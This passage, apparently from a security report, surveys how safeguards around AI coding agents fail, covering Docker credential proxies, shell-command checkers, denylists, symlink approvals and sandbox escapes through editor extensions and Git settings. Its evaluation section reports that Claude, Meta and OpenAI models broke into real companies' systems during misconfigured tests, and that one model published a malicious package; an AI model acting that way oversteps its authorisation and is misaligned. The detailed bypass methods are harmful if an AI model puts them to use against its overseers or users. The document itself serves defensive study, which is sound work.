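A check can also work at first and lapse later. Docker Sandboxes runs coding agents, including Claude Code and Codex, inside small virtual machines. The agent usually needs an API key, a secret string that a service such as Anthropic's uses to identify and bill the customer. According to PCQuest, the real key stays outside the virtual machine, and a proxy on the developer's computer handles authentication with the service, so an agent under an attacker's influence cannot read it.

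The design moves the risk to the destination, because whoever receives the request also receives the key. Docker therefore recorded which domains the developer had approved for each key. The destinations come from a kit, which is a package that sets up a particular agent in the sandbox. Third parties can also publish kits.

Peyton Kennedy, a researcher at the security company Endor Labs, found that Docker recorded the approved domains but did not go on enforcing them. According to IT之家's *请升级：Docker 沙箱曝泄密漏洞，影响 OpenAI、GitHub 等 AI 服务*, a Chinese news report of 2 December 2026, later runs checked only whether the developer had approved the service. Write D(s) for the set of domains that the developer approved for service s. The intended rule and the one the software applied on later runs were then:

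intended: send the key for s to domain d only if d is in D(s)

applied: send the key for s to domain d if the developer has ever approved s

The two produce the same result as long as the kit keeps its original destination. If the kit's publisher, or someone who has taken over the publisher's account, releases an update that names a different server, the proxy sends the real key there without requesting approval. The log would not have helped an administrator much, because it recorded an ordinary allowed connection and did not show that the proxy had added a key to the request.

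The flaw, CVE-2026-136998, affected versions from 0.43.0 until Docker fixed it in 0.55.0, released on 30 November 2026. Thirteen built-in services, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and GitHub, shared the faulty code. A thief can run up charges with a stolen AI key, and may be able to read private source code with a stolen GitHub token, depending on the token's permissions. Kennedy demonstrated the flaw with a test key for Anthropic's service. The published findings do not establish that attackers exploited the flaw widely.

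Docker had already fixed a related problem in a much earlier version. The release note for that version, reproduced in NewReleases' *github docker/sbx-releases v0.33.0-rc3*, states the intended rule that the software drops credentials whose destination domains the user's settings do not approve. It also reports a fix for a defect that had limited this strict setting to one agent, Codex.

Version 0.55.0 enforces the approved destinations for API keys and for OAuth, a sign-in method that uses temporary tokens instead of a fixed key. If a credential has no approved destination on record, the software now treats the approval as missing. Docker had made a similar change on 3 November for user-defined secrets, which the proxy now inserts only if the user has named a destination. In both cases, a missing destination now leads to a refusal, so the user finds out about it.

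Meged argues, as Help Net Security reports, that agent harnesses often classify something as safe early on, and later components rely on that classification without checking whether it still holds. The Docker flaw fits this pattern well, because the developer's approval was sound when they gave it, but the kit they approved later changed. The remedy is to check again at the point of use.

A test of this kind needs two runs. In the first, the tester approves a kit with a dummy key. The tester then changes the kit's destination to a second server they control and runs it again, which should trigger a new approval request or a refusal. The first run alone cannot show whether the restriction is applied, because the approved and requested domains still match.

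### Test environments with an open connection

In each of the three products, a restriction existed but failed under some condition. In a group of cybersecurity tests in 2026, the network restriction was absent, although the people in charge believed it was in place. Irregular, a Tel Aviv company, ran the test environments. ComplexDiscovery names OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta as clients of Irregular.

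The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a simulated machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text. As in AISI's tests, developers often switch off the filters against cyber misuse, so isolation from the internet has to prevent much of the misuse that the filters would otherwise block.

#### What Anthropic found in its records

*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes three incidents in which Claude gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems. The prompts had told Claude that it was in a simulation and had no internet access, but the machines had a live connection. Anthropic attributes this to a misconfiguration and a misunderstanding between itself and Irregular. It began reviewing its past tests on 23 July 2026 and reported a week later that the incidents spanned six of the 141,006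 runs it had reviewed. On 21 July, OpenAI had disclosed that its own models had broken out of a test environment. In that case the network rule worked, but the package server it permitted had a flaw.

The total later rose to four incidents and seven runs. While assembling transcripts for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, Anthropic found a set that its first search had missed, which contained an incident from January 2026. It then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts, including many unrelated to cybersecurity. An initial scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. The review found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

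Four of the seven runs hit the same company, whose web address matched the name of the fictional company that Claude Opus 4.7 was supposed to attack. When the model had trouble reaching the simulated target, it found the real company online, extracted credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of production data. In another incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems, one of which belonged to a security company whose credentials the model then used. An internal research model, also unable to reach its target, scanned about 9,000 others and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the company was real. In the January incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third-party systems after it was unable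 to abort its task.

#### Meta and OpenAI

Meta's public account is much shorter. US senator Blunt Rochester (2026), who wrote to Meta's chief executive about the matter, dates the disclosure to 5 August and identifies the model as Muse Spark 1.1. In a statement reproduced in Willison's (2026) *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, a Meta spokesperson attributed the internet access to "a misconfiguration by Irregular" and confirmed that the model had exploited a vulnerability at another company. Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* cites a person familiar with the matter who said the model also changed that company's internal systems.

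Irregular told Reuters, as Cyber Daily reported, that this was the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" Anthropic had disclosed. It added that the incident involved no sandbox escape, which is accurate in that the model had no barrier to break through. The day before Meta's disclosure, OpenAI (2026) had reported its own case from Irregular's environment. There too, the prompt had ruled out internet access, the fictional target's name matched a real domain, and the model attacked the real website.

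Meta attributes the error to Irregular, whereas Anthropic describes a misunderstanding between the two firms and says it is approaching the fixes as if the responsibility were its own. Anthropic does not identify the setting that was wrong. This makes little difference to the classification. It was an incorrect implementation because the design required isolation and the rule was missing at the network boundary that should have enforced it.

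#### How far the models' own judgement helped

Anthropic at first described the incidents as closer to a harness and operational failure than an alignment failure, because Claude's reasoning had described the real systems as part of a simulation. After a fuller analysis, it withdrew that emphasis. It now believes that the models' reasoning was biased towards explanations that let them continue, and that they were reckless in pursuing the task.

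Anthropic gathered part of the evidence by restarting the models at points in the original transcripts with altered information. When Anthropic made it clearer that the environment was real, Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater chance of harm but still took offensive actions, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the exercise included it. It went ahead with the attack much less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised it. The research model continued in most of the reruns, so its original decision to stop may have been luck.

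Newer models did better, but not well enough to rely on. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 scenario, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic is cautious about how far these figures apply to the real world, but they suggest that a model's restraint is a weak substitute for a missing network rule. Anthropic believes the incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended.

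#### The connection test

A tester can check that outside access is blocked before the exercise starts by trying to reach an outside address from a machine inside the environment and confirming that the attempt fails. This is probably the simplest of the tests in these cases, and it doesn't need an AI model. It should cover every machine the model can use and every route out, since one blocked address does not prove that the rest are blocked. Anthropic acknowledged that carefully validating all internet paths beforehand would have helped to reveal the problem sooner.

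Anthropic gives a partial explanation in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The company had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment, and needed a process for verifying that a sandbox was sealed. A company-wide security effort that began in April had tightened many internal systems but missed evaluations, especially those run by outside firms. Anthropic monitored some high-risk evaluations as they happened, but it generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts afterwards.

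Sampling is a poor way to find a fault like this. A random 1% sample of the 141,006 runs would have had about a 6% chance (1 − 0.99⁶) of including any of the six runs first reported. Reviewers might have noticed the open connection in a less serious run, but only if the model had used it. A connection test would have found it whatever the model did. The earliest known incident dates from January, but according to Anthropic neither company knew of the misconfiguration until late July. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had not noticed the intrusions either.

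Anthropic now asks every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to run cyber evaluations, by default, with no outside connection except to the model's own interface, and to verify this before each one. Testers should also have the model try to escape, under close human supervision and ideally inside a second sandbox, and tell it to stop and report if it succeeds. They should confirm that each exercise has a solution, because a model that cannot reach its target tends to look elsewhere, as several of these models did.

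The guidance also recommends writing "You should not access the internet" in the prompt instead of "You do not have internet access". The second sentence describes the configuration, and when the configuration was wrong, it gave the models a reason to regard real systems as simulated. An instruction not to use the internet would still have applied.

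## Checks that read a command or path differently from the system that runs it

Even when the software applies a restriction every time, the check can misjudge what a command will do. The harness receives a shell command as a line of text, and the check must decide from that text whether to let it run. If the command is allowed, the shell interprets the line, and the program named in it interprets the arguments. The check therefore has to predict what other software will do with the text, and its prediction is often wrong. *ParseGap* (Li, 2026) counted 171 public security advisories between July 2025 and October 2026 about ways to bypass the approval of shell commands. Of these, 58 concerned ten mainstream coding agents and 113 concerned OpenClaw, an open-source agent.

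### Two readings of one line

Suppose a policy lets an agent run `showtext`, an invented program that prints a text file, and the agent requests this:

`showtext "salt; pepper"`

A semicolon normally separates two shell commands, but inside a quoted file name it is part of the name, so the shell runs only one command. A check that ignored the quotation marks would find a second command and block a harmless request. The reverse mistake is worse, because a check that treats a semicolon as quoted when the shell does not will approve a line containing a command it never examined.

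Even if the check and the shell divide the line in the same way, the arguments may matter. If `showtext` has an option that saves the text to another file, a check based only on the program's name will approve a write as if it were a read. The developer may have defined an alias, a short name that the shell replaces with a longer command, so that `showtext` runs something the rule's author never considered. Or the program may read a settings file in the project folder that names a helper program to start, in which case the same command text would do different things in two folders.

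Claude Code has had several flaws of this sort. In NVD's *CVE-2026-24053*, the check misread syntax specific to the zsh shell, so the agent could write outside its working folder without asking. In OSV's *GHSA-qgqw-h4xq-7w8w* (2026), a parsing error let the file-search program `find` run untrusted commands. In OSV's *CVE-2026-25722* (2026), the check did not properly account for a change of directory before a write, so the agent could move into a protected folder and change files there without confirmation.

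### How ParseGap compares a decision with its effect

ParseGap is a testing tool that measures such disagreements by running both sides. Write Eff(s, σ) for the processes that start and the lasting file changes that result when the shell Bash runs the command s in a state σ. The state consists of the project folder, the files outside it and the environment variables. A command is "active" if Eff(s, σ) contains at least one effect that the policy forbids. Li's definition is then:

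violation: s is active, and the checker's decision on s is "allow"

The first condition matters because many attack commands in test collections are malformed and do nothing, so counting them would distort the rates.

ParseGap passes each command to the vendor's unmodified checker and records the decision. Separately, it runs the same command in Bash inside an isolated container with no network, and records which programs start and which files change. It resets the project folder before every run. The main policy in the tests was read-only and permitted 18 programs for inspecting files, six read-only subcommands of Git (the standard tool for tracking changes to source code), and restricted forms of two other programs. Li assembled 4,174 active test cases, including replays of published advisories, systematic variations of shell syntax, and little-known features of permitted programs.

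The eight agents were Roo Code, Cline, Continue, OpenCode, Gemini CLI, Qwen Code, Mistral Vibe and Codex CLI. All of them check a command and then hand the original text to a shell, which interprets it afresh. Li left out closed-source tools whose terms forbid automated benchmarking. The tests led back to 17 root causes:

| Type of root cause | Number |
|---|---|
| The checker divides the text into commands or words differently from the shell | 7 |
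| One permission rule wrongly overrides another | 1 |
| The checker misses the effect of an argument, an environment variable or redirected output | 5 |
| The sandbox or the classifier of dangerous commands fails to protect | 2 |
| A default for unattended use permits the action | 2 |

Li counts the first 15 as enforcement defects. The last two are permissive defaults, under which the agent does what its settings allow.

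### What the eight checkers allowed

One of the parsing defects is in an open-source library that Mistral Vibe and Gemini CLI both use. For certain inputs, the library merges a second command into the arguments of the first, so the rules in both products that explicitly prohibited the second command did not match it. Qwen Code's check correctly detected a command nested inside another and called for the user's approval, but a later step changed "ask" to "allow" if the user had a rule allowing the outer command.

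On a collection of 968 adversarial commands, Mistral Vibe's checker allowed 0.9% and Roo Code's allowed 45.9%. On replays of 33 attacks from published advisories, the share allowed ranged from 6.1% for Continue to 63.6% for Cline and Qwen Code. These figures depend on what Li put into each collection, so they are better for comparing checkers than for estimating the risk to a user.

Some programs that normally display text can also write to a file or start another program when given certain arguments, and every checker allowed some commands that used such arguments. One collection had 55 active cases, all using permitted programs, in which the checker and the shell read every word the same way. Continue allowed 9 of them, and six other checkers allowed between 39 and 47. Mistral Vibe allowed 20, even though its developers had written special guards for 15 individual programs. How to classify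 these failures depends on the written rule. If the rule is "read only", the check computed it wrongly, which is an incorrect implementation. If the operator wrote "allow this program", the check applied the rule correctly, and the program was a vulnerable permitted surface.

Codex CLI had a second layer of protection, a read-only sandbox, which should have contained such mistakes. Tested alone, the sandbox prevented lasting file changes in all 55 cases. But when a command matched one of the operator's allow rules, Codex ran it without the sandbox, even in read-only mode. With the read-only policy configured as allow rules, 39 of the 55 cases passed the check and so ran without the sandbox. An operator who added a rule to avoid being asked about harmless commands would also have removed the sandbox from any harmful command that matched the rule.

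Li then tested the complete agents with two models, GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Seven of the eight agents ran with configured restrictions, and all seven produced a forbidden effect with both models. GPT-5.6 Luna produced the effect in 32 of 33 trials and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in 24 of 33. In six of the nine trials where DeepSeek V4.1 Flash did not, the model's own refusal to call the shell prevented the harm. The eighth agent, Continue, also produced forbidden effects, but it ran in a mode that allows shell commands by default.

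In most of these trials, Li told the model directly to run the command. They show that the effect is possible but give little evidence of how often an attacker could cause it. In a smaller set on OpenCode and Roo Code, Li put the instructions in a project's README file instead. The attack worked in all nine trials with GPT-5.6 Luna and in three of nine with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

Li reported the defects to the vendors and the library's maintainers on 22 November 2026, gave them 90 days to make repairs, and withheld the exact triggers. Two of the projects, Roo Code and Continue, were already archived, so repairs there are unlikely.

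### Running only what the check approved

Li's fix, ShellPlan, parses the command text only once. It turns the text into a structured plan, checks the plan, and starts the programs in it directly, without a shell. A parsing mistake can still produce the wrong result, but the program that runs is the one that was checked. This doesn't restrict the arguments passed to a program, and an early version still allowed 32 of the 55 cases built from permitted programs. ShellPlan therefore also lists the acceptable options for each of 20 programs and refers anything else to the user. It never changes the operating system's sandbox.

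The final version allowed none of the 4,174 active cases. In an experiment with ten models, attacks succeeded in 62 of 90 runs without a check and in none with ShellPlan. Li designed both the repair and the attack collections, so these zeros are weaker evidence than they would be if someone else had designed the tests.

How much ShellPlan disrupts harmless work depends on the agent. Of 161 harmless read-only commands, it referred 12 (7.5%) to the user. The ten-model experiment had no user to approve commands, and the number of harmless tasks completed fell from 93 to 74 out of 100. The six frontier models went from 60 to 56 of their 60 tasks, because they usually rephrased the command or used another tool. The four smaller models fell from 33 to 18 of their 40. Four of the ten tasks deliberately asked for shell features that ShellPlan doesn't support, so the overall drop is larger than it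 would be in ordinary use.

Results on recorded sessions from real projects were more mixed. In one set, ShellPlan admitted 343 of 456 read-only steps. In another it admitted none of 108, because the agent began every command with a change of directory, which ShellPlan does not handle. In one case, ShellPlan ran a harmless command and printed a different result from Bash. The repair also helps little when an operator permits a program meant to run the project's own code. With a test runner on the allowlist, 44 approved commands had effects that the read-only policy forbade.

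### Denylists that miss a synonym

The same problem is harder for a denylist, because it has to name every command that could produce the forbidden effect. *One Goal, Many Commands* (Chen and Lin, 2026) examined 1,709 denylists, containing 13,332 rules, that developers had published on GitHub for Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode. One was meant to keep the agent from printing files that hold passwords and keys. It blocked six common programs for displaying or searching text, but not the programs for copying and comparing files, which can also print a file's contents.

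Chen and Lin's pipeline, ShellSieve, searches for such omissions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reads a command's documentation and proposes a way to use it for one of seven file operations: reading, writing, creating, deleting, copying, or changing a file's permissions or owner. ShellSieve then runs the proposal in a sandbox on a prepared file and counts it only if it works. To test a read, it puts a random marker in the file and checks whether the marker appears in the output. If the attempt fails, the model gets the error message and up to five chances to correct the proposal.

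A denylist is "fragile" for an operation if it blocks at least one command that performs the operation and misses at least one other. For each operation, the study calculates:

fragile share = (denylists that block some commands for the operation but not all) / (denylists that block at least one command for it)

This share ranged from 69.0% to 98.6% across the seven operations. Each percentage is out of the lists that tried to prevent that operation, not all 1,709 lists, so a list that never tried to prevent copying is left out of the figure for copying.

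The definition infers the author's intention from what the author blocked, which is reasonable but imperfect. Some omissions are probably deliberate, because the command has legitimate uses. Chen and Lin found evidence for this. Commands that perform several of the operations got past a median of 664 lists, compared with 281 for commands that perform only one. Less popular commands were also more likely to get past the lists, which suggests that many authors had not thought of them. Obscure features were not the main problem, since 40.1% of the commands whose short public help page mentions the operation were confirmed gaps, compared with 5.7% of the others.

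The model will have missed some commands that work, so in that respect the figures are too low. Filling the gaps by hand is hardly practical, because a list meant to prevent reading would need 217 more commands on average on the study's Debian Linux system. In auto mode, Anthropic's Claude Code uses a built-in list of programs that can run arbitrary code. It sends these programs to a model for review, so that a user's allowlist cannot approve them automatically. Chen and Lin found that this list was incomplete too, omitting a standard text-processing tool that can start a shell. They reported this to Anthropic, which was still reviewing the report when they wrote.

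A check can parse a command and match every rule correctly, yet still let through something the rules' author wanted to prevent. A denylist permits whatever it doesn't name, so its gaps leave the system vulnerable.

### A Git command that Codex trusted by name

An allowlist avoids the need to list every dangerous command, but its entries can be too broad. *Names Are Not Objects* (Commey, 2026) describes a flaw in Codex CLI that Ariel Fogel of Pillar Security disclosed as "GitPwned". Codex's allowlist included a Git command that normally displays a past change. One of the command's options saves the output to a file, and an attacker could use it to overwrite the project's Git configuration. The next routine Git command would then start a program named in that configuration. A reviewer would consider both commands safe from their names.

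Commey reproduced the mechanism against two simplified defences. A tool allowlist failed to stop it, and so did an allowlist combined with a sandbox, because Git has to be able to write its own files in the project folder. A filter on the command's options did stop it. In November 2026, Li tested the same Git command in live runs of Codex under an operator's allow rule, and it still produced a forbidden effect. Because the operator wrote that rule, the result does not show whether OpenAI had repaired the built-in list. Li sent the findings to vendors including OpenAI.

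### Three rounds of repairs to Claude Code

Novee's work on Claude Code shows what can happen when a vendor repairs such flaws one at a time. Elad Meged, who had also attacked Gemini CLI's repository, tested the GitHub workflow that Anthropic ran on Claude Code's repository with default settings. Underhill (2026) reported in *Black Hat 2026* that a single untrusted GitHub issue could be enough to compromise workflows of this type. An attendee's notes on Meged's conference talk, *Elad Meged (Novee Security)*, describe three rounds.

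In the first, the workflow had approved a few Git commands in advance because nobody would be present to approve them. Twenty-three checks searched each command for suspicious shell syntax. One of the approved commands has an option that names a program for Git to start, and using that option required no suspicious syntax. The agent could therefore run a program of the attacker's choice and expose the workflow's secrets. Anthropic responded by removing most of the workflow's shell access, including that Git command.

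The second round exploited a mismatch between two lists. Claude Code automatically approved more than 40 commands as read-only, while a shorter list confined certain commands to the project folder. A command that appeared only on the first list could read files anywhere on the machine. Anthropic initially replied that this was outside its threat model, meaning the attacks it designs the product to resist, and that it had never intended the restriction as a security barrier. It added that it would be interested in a way to extract data. Meged found one in a reporting feature that published the results of tool calls. Anthropic closed that channel, but the agent could still read the files.

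In the third round, Meged found another way to send data out, through the tool that fetches web pages. The tool fetched pages from about 98 hosts without asking permission, including Hugging Face, a site where anyone can publish AI models. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-54316* (2026), the tool checked only the hostname, so it also approved pages that an attacker controlled. Hugging Face counts some requests as downloads, so an attacker who could place text in the agent's input could have it make requests that encoded secret data in public download counts. OSV rates the flaw 6.0, or medium, and MITRE's *CVE-2026-54316* (2026) records the fix in version 2.1.163. The check identified the host correctly, but approving the host allowed too much, so this flaw is a vulnerable permitted surface, unlike the misjudged Git command in the first round.

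Anthropic made the three repairs over about three months and paid a bounty in every round. Meged told Help Net Security that the fixes "weren't inadequate or lazy" and that each closed its specific hole. But each fix also showed where the new boundary lay, and so where to look next. Meged criticizes paying for individual bugs because it lets a vendor treat them as unrelated, and contrasts this with Google, which called its response an "Update to the Trust Model". The criticism is fair but incomplete, because the repairs did make attacks harder. In the first round the attacker could run any program, while by the third the attacker had to leak the secret through a download counter.

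### The file on the screen and the file on the disk

File paths cause the same trouble as commands. The operating system decides which file a path refers to, so a check that compares paths as text can go wrong. Claude Code once made the mistake illustrated earlier with the invented "shop" and "shop-backup" folders, by testing whether a path began with the working folder's name. GitLab's *CVE-2026-25724* (2026) describes a subtler error involving a symbolic link, a small file-system entry that points to another path. Opening the link opens the file it points to, so if a user had forbidden Claude Code to read a file, the agent could still read it through a link with a different name.

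*GhostApproval*, published by the security company Wiz in July 2026, describes a related flaw in six coding assistants. A malicious project contains a link that is named like an ordinary settings file but points to a sensitive file in the developer's home folder. The project's instructions ask the assistant to update the settings. If the assistant asks for permission, it displays the link's name, and the developer approves what looks like a small change inside the project. The assistant then writes to the sensitive file, which may control who can log in to the machine. ITPro's *Flaws in some of the most popular AI coding tools* reports no evidence that attackers have exploited the flaw.

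The assistants and their vendors' responses differed considerably:

| Assistant | What the user saw | Vendor's response by 8 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Q Developer | An "Undo" button after the write | Fixed on 27 May |
| Google Antigravity | A permission request with the link's name | Fixed on 22 May |
| Cursor | A proposed change under the link's name | Fixed in version 3.0, announced on 5 June |
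| Augment | No request before reading or writing | Acknowledged in February, no fix announced |
| Windsurf | "Accept" and "Reject" buttons after the write | Acknowledged on 23 June, no further news |
| Claude Code | A permission request with the link's name | Rejected as outside the threat model |

Amazon Q, Augment and Windsurf did not wait for approval before writing, so showing the correct path would not have helped their users in time. In the other three products, users could refuse the write, but the information they saw was misleading. In Claude Code, the model's reasoning had correctly identified the file as a link to Claude's own settings, but the permission request named only the link.

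Anthropic rejected the report because the user had confirmed before the session began that they trusted the folder, and had then approved the specific change. Wiz replies that approval means little if the request names the wrong file. I think most security engineers would side with Wiz, because asking about each change is meant to catch problems that trusting the folder in general did not.

The position also seems inconsistent with the handling of the link flaw described above, which became public as a vulnerability eight days before Wiz submitted its report. The difference may be that the earlier flaw broke a rule the user had written, whereas here the user had clicked "yes".

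The two companies also disagree about when Claude Code began warning about links before writing to sensitive files. Wiz says versions from 2.1.173 give this warning. Anthropic replied on 7 July that it had shipped the warning in version 2.1.32 on 5 February, nine days before the report arrived. Yet Wiz lists the later version 2.1.42 as affected, and its account does not resolve the conflict.

### When the answer changes after the check

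Wiz recommends that assistants resolve links before they display a request, warn if the real file is outside the project, and write nothing until the user agrees. This would have prevented the attacks in GhostApproval, but a resolved path can go out of date. Suppose a check confirms that `reports` is an ordinary folder inside the project. If another program then replaces it with a link to the developer's home folder before the agent writes to `reports`, the file ends up in the home folder.

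Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use error. The check examines the object a name refers to at one time, and the write affects the object it refers to later. The approval is valid only if they are the same object. Agents make this harder to guarantee, because an attacker who controls the agent may be able to make it run the program that changes what the name refers to. Human approval also lengthens the interval between check and write from a fraction of a second to minutes. Docker's kits involved a similar error over a longer period, when an approval remained in effect after the destination it was for no longer existed. Rashidi argues that researchers should study such errors together with attacks on the protocol that connects agents to tools, since both involve a decision based on a state that no longer holds.

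Commey proposes applying the policy to the actual object, such as a file, and then acting only on that object. The prototype, Zero-Trust Agent Cells (ZTAC), runs the agent in a sandbox on macOS, where it can reach files, programs and the network only through a separate program called the broker. When the agent asks to read a file, the broker follows any links, records the inode (the number by which the file system identifies the actual file), and applies the policy to that file. It then opens the path one folder at a time, refuses any link that has appeared in the meantime, and checks that the inode still matches.

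Similarly, if a request for `config.txt` leads to a file of passwords, the reviewer asked to approve it sees the password file's name. The approval covers that file and that request, expires after ten minutes, and can be used once. Programs that the broker starts run in a second sandbox, which enforces the same path rules and stops them from starting other programs.

### What ZTAC stopped and what it cost

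Commey tested 74 scripted attacks and checked whether each achieved the attacker's goal. All 74 succeeded without a defence. An allowlist of tools reduced this to 66, and adding a command sandbox modelled on those in current products reduced it to 56. ZTAC blocked 58 of the 74 attacks and held 14 for a reviewer, while the other two succeeded. Both disguised a secret and sent it to an address that the policy allowed.

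Ten of the attacks reproduced incidents that researchers had disclosed in 2025 and 2026, including GitPwned and GhostApproval. All ten succeeded against the allowlist, and six succeeded against the version with a sandbox. ZTAC blocked seven and held three for review. Commey reproduced the mechanisms without running the affected products, so the comparison is better evidence for the design than for how any commercial agent ranks.

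ZTAC prevented some normal work. It completed 43 of 46 single operations, with eight requests for approval, but only four of seven full workflows. The three that failed were creating a separate Python environment, running a build that starts another program, and committing all edited files in one step. Many real projects depend on at least one of these. The delay was small, about 4 milliseconds for a request that does no work.

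Commey also found eight flaws in ZTAC itself while building the tests. Seven of them confused a name with an object, the error ZTAC was designed to prevent. In one, a reviewer approved reading a harmless certificate through a link. The agent then pointed the link at a password file, and the approval still worked. In another, a program could swap a folder for a link between the check and the read. The swap succeeded in all ten trials with two overlapping defences removed, and failed every time with either one in place. Commey fixed all eight flaws.

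The guarantee assumes that nothing outside ZTAC changes the project during a request, but a developer's editor might. For files that other programs will later run, ZTAC relies on a list of known kinds, such as editor tasks and Git's own files, which somebody has to keep current. No list can show whether a test that the agent has legitimately edited is safe for the developer to run the next day.

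## Files written inside the sandbox and run outside it

A sandbox that confines an agent's writes to the project folder protects the rest of the machine only if nothing outside the sandbox runs the files the agent writes. Many programs on a developer's computer do. Editors look for a language interpreter when a project opens, Git integrations scan for changes, and task runners start jobs that the project defines. In July 2026 the security company Pillar Security published seven ways to cross the boundaries of four coding agents (Cursor, Codex, Gemini CLI and Google's Antigravity). *The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, 2026) explains that in almost every case the agent wrote something that a trusted program outside the sandbox later ran, loaded or treated as safe, so it did not have to break the sandbox directly.

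In *The Race to Ship AI Tools Left Security Behind*, Kalendarov, Zamir and Beber, from a company other than Pillar, also report recurring weaknesses at trust boundaries in Claude Code, Gemini CLI, Codex CLI, Cursor and GitHub Copilot.

### Three layers of the boundary

Cohen and colleagues divide a sandbox's boundary into three layers. Direct execution is what the agent's own process can run. Workspace writes are the files it can create or change. Host trust is what programs outside the sandbox later do with those files. Most products control the agent's process, but host trust gets much less attention.

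The layers imply a simple condition. Write W for the set of files the agent may write, and X for the set of files that programs outside the sandbox will run or search for commands to run. The sandbox contains the agent only if the two sets have no file in common:

W ∩ X = ∅

The sandbox designer chooses W, but X depends on the editor, its extensions and whatever else the developer has installed. An update to any of these can enlarge X.

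Four of Pillar's seven findings are overlaps between W and X. (The others are the Git command that Codex trusted by name, a reachable Docker service and a sandbox profile that allowed too much.)

### A Python environment inside the project

A Python virtual environment is a folder that holds an interpreter (the program that runs Python code) and the libraries one project needs. Developers usually keep it inside the project, and an agent often has good reason to create or change one.

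In *The sandbox let me edit a venv, and something else ran it*, Lisichkin (2026) describes how Cursor's agent, acting on injected instructions, replaced a virtual environment's Python interpreter with another program. Cursor's sandbox allowed the write because the file was in the project. Cursor also comes with a Python extension that runs outside the sandbox. When the developer opens a project, the extension looks for environments and runs each interpreter it finds to learn its version. It therefore ran the substituted program with the developer's full permissions, which let the program change files in the home folder that the agent could not.

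To confirm this, Lisichkin had the substituted program record which process had started it. The records, from February 2026, list Cursor's extension process. A ban on writing to folders with the customary names would have failed because the extension recognises an environment by its contents. The records show that it ran programs from folders called "data_cache" and "build_output".

Lisichkin gave the agent its instructions openly in the prompt, so the demonstration proves that the route existed but gives little evidence of how often hidden text would lead an agent to use it. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-73217 Detail* (2026), the flaw affected Cursor on macOS when the agent ran in the mode that executes commands automatically inside the sandbox.

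### Hooks, editor tasks and Git metadata

Hooks follow the same pattern. To be compatible with Claude Code, Cursor read hook settings from the folder where Claude Code keeps them. Cohen (2026) found in *The hook was already in the workspace* that the sandboxed agent could create a hook settings file there. When the agent finished its turn, Cursor's hook engine ran the command in the file without asking for approval. In Claude Code's own hook flaw, the file came with the project and its command ran before the trust question appeared. In Cursor's case, the file might not exist until the middle of a session, so a question asked when the project opened would come too early to cover it.

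Antigravity, which is built on Microsoft's VS Code, had this problem with editor tasks. A VS Code project can define a task that starts whenever someone opens the folder. Antigravity's file-writing tools blocked writes to Git's folder and several sensitive files in the editor's settings folder, but the denylist omitted the file that defines tasks. Lisichkin (2026), in *A time bomb in .vscode*, had the agent write a task and switch on automatic execution. After the user restarted the editor and reopened the project, the editor's task runner executed the command outside Antigravity's Secure Mode.

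Cursor's sandbox blocked writes to a project's Git configuration, which can name helper programs for Git to start. The rule covered only the configuration's usual path, but Git lets a user keep this data in a folder with another name. In *Git directories do not have to be called .git* (Cohen, 2026), the agent created a new repository that way, with a configuration that named a helper. Cursor's Git extension detected the repository and used Git to check its status, which caused Git to start the helper. The helper opened the calculator, which the agent had been unable to do from inside the sandbox.

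The last of these has turned out to be widespread. According to the security vendor Grith, in September 2026 Francisco Rosales of Manifold Security published eight findings in seven coding agents, all based on the same Git setting. Four were still unpatched at publication. When Grith tested one hostile configuration, Git ran the attacker's command both with its standard settings and with a protection introduced in 2022. Git did not run the command when the caller blanked the setting, as Claude Code now does on every call.

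### Each component kept its own rule

In the Python case, the sandbox allowed the agent to write only inside the project, and the agent wrote only there. The extension was supposed to run the project's interpreter and report its version, which it did. The designer's policy was that the agent should run nothing on the host without approval, but no component was responsible for enforcing that policy as a whole.

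The extension has the same problem as Hardy's compiler, which overwrote the billing file with an authority the user lacked. It acts with the developer's authority on a file from a less trusted source, and it can't tell where the file came from. This design was tolerable while people wrote their own projects' configuration and reviewed what they took from others, but agents routinely write such files after reading text from strangers.

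In each case, the write exploits a vulnerable permitted surface and the later command takes an alternative path. The Git case also includes an incorrect implementation, because Cursor's designers had meant to protect Git's configuration file but the check misidentified it.

A log of the agent's process would show it creating or editing project files, which agents do routinely, and nothing forbidden. The harmful command, if anything recorded it, would appear under the editor's extension or task runner, which also routinely start programs. In Antigravity, the file write and the harmful command could be days apart. Someone reading the records would need to connect the write, the program that later read the file, and the process it started.

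Operating-system enforcement alone does not close the gap. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk*, published in January 2026, argues for controls at that level because a harness can no longer track a command once that command has started another program. But a sandbox around the agent does not cover the editor's extension, because the editor started it.

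### Instructions left for a second agent

The program that later reads the file can also be another agent. OpenAI's Codex repository had an automated workflow for spotting duplicate bug reports. According to *Elad Meged (Novee Security)*, the workflow ran Codex twice in one job, on the same copy of the project. The first run read and classified the bug report, which anyone could write. Ordinary code then checked the classification. The second run had a GitHub token, which it used to apply the label.

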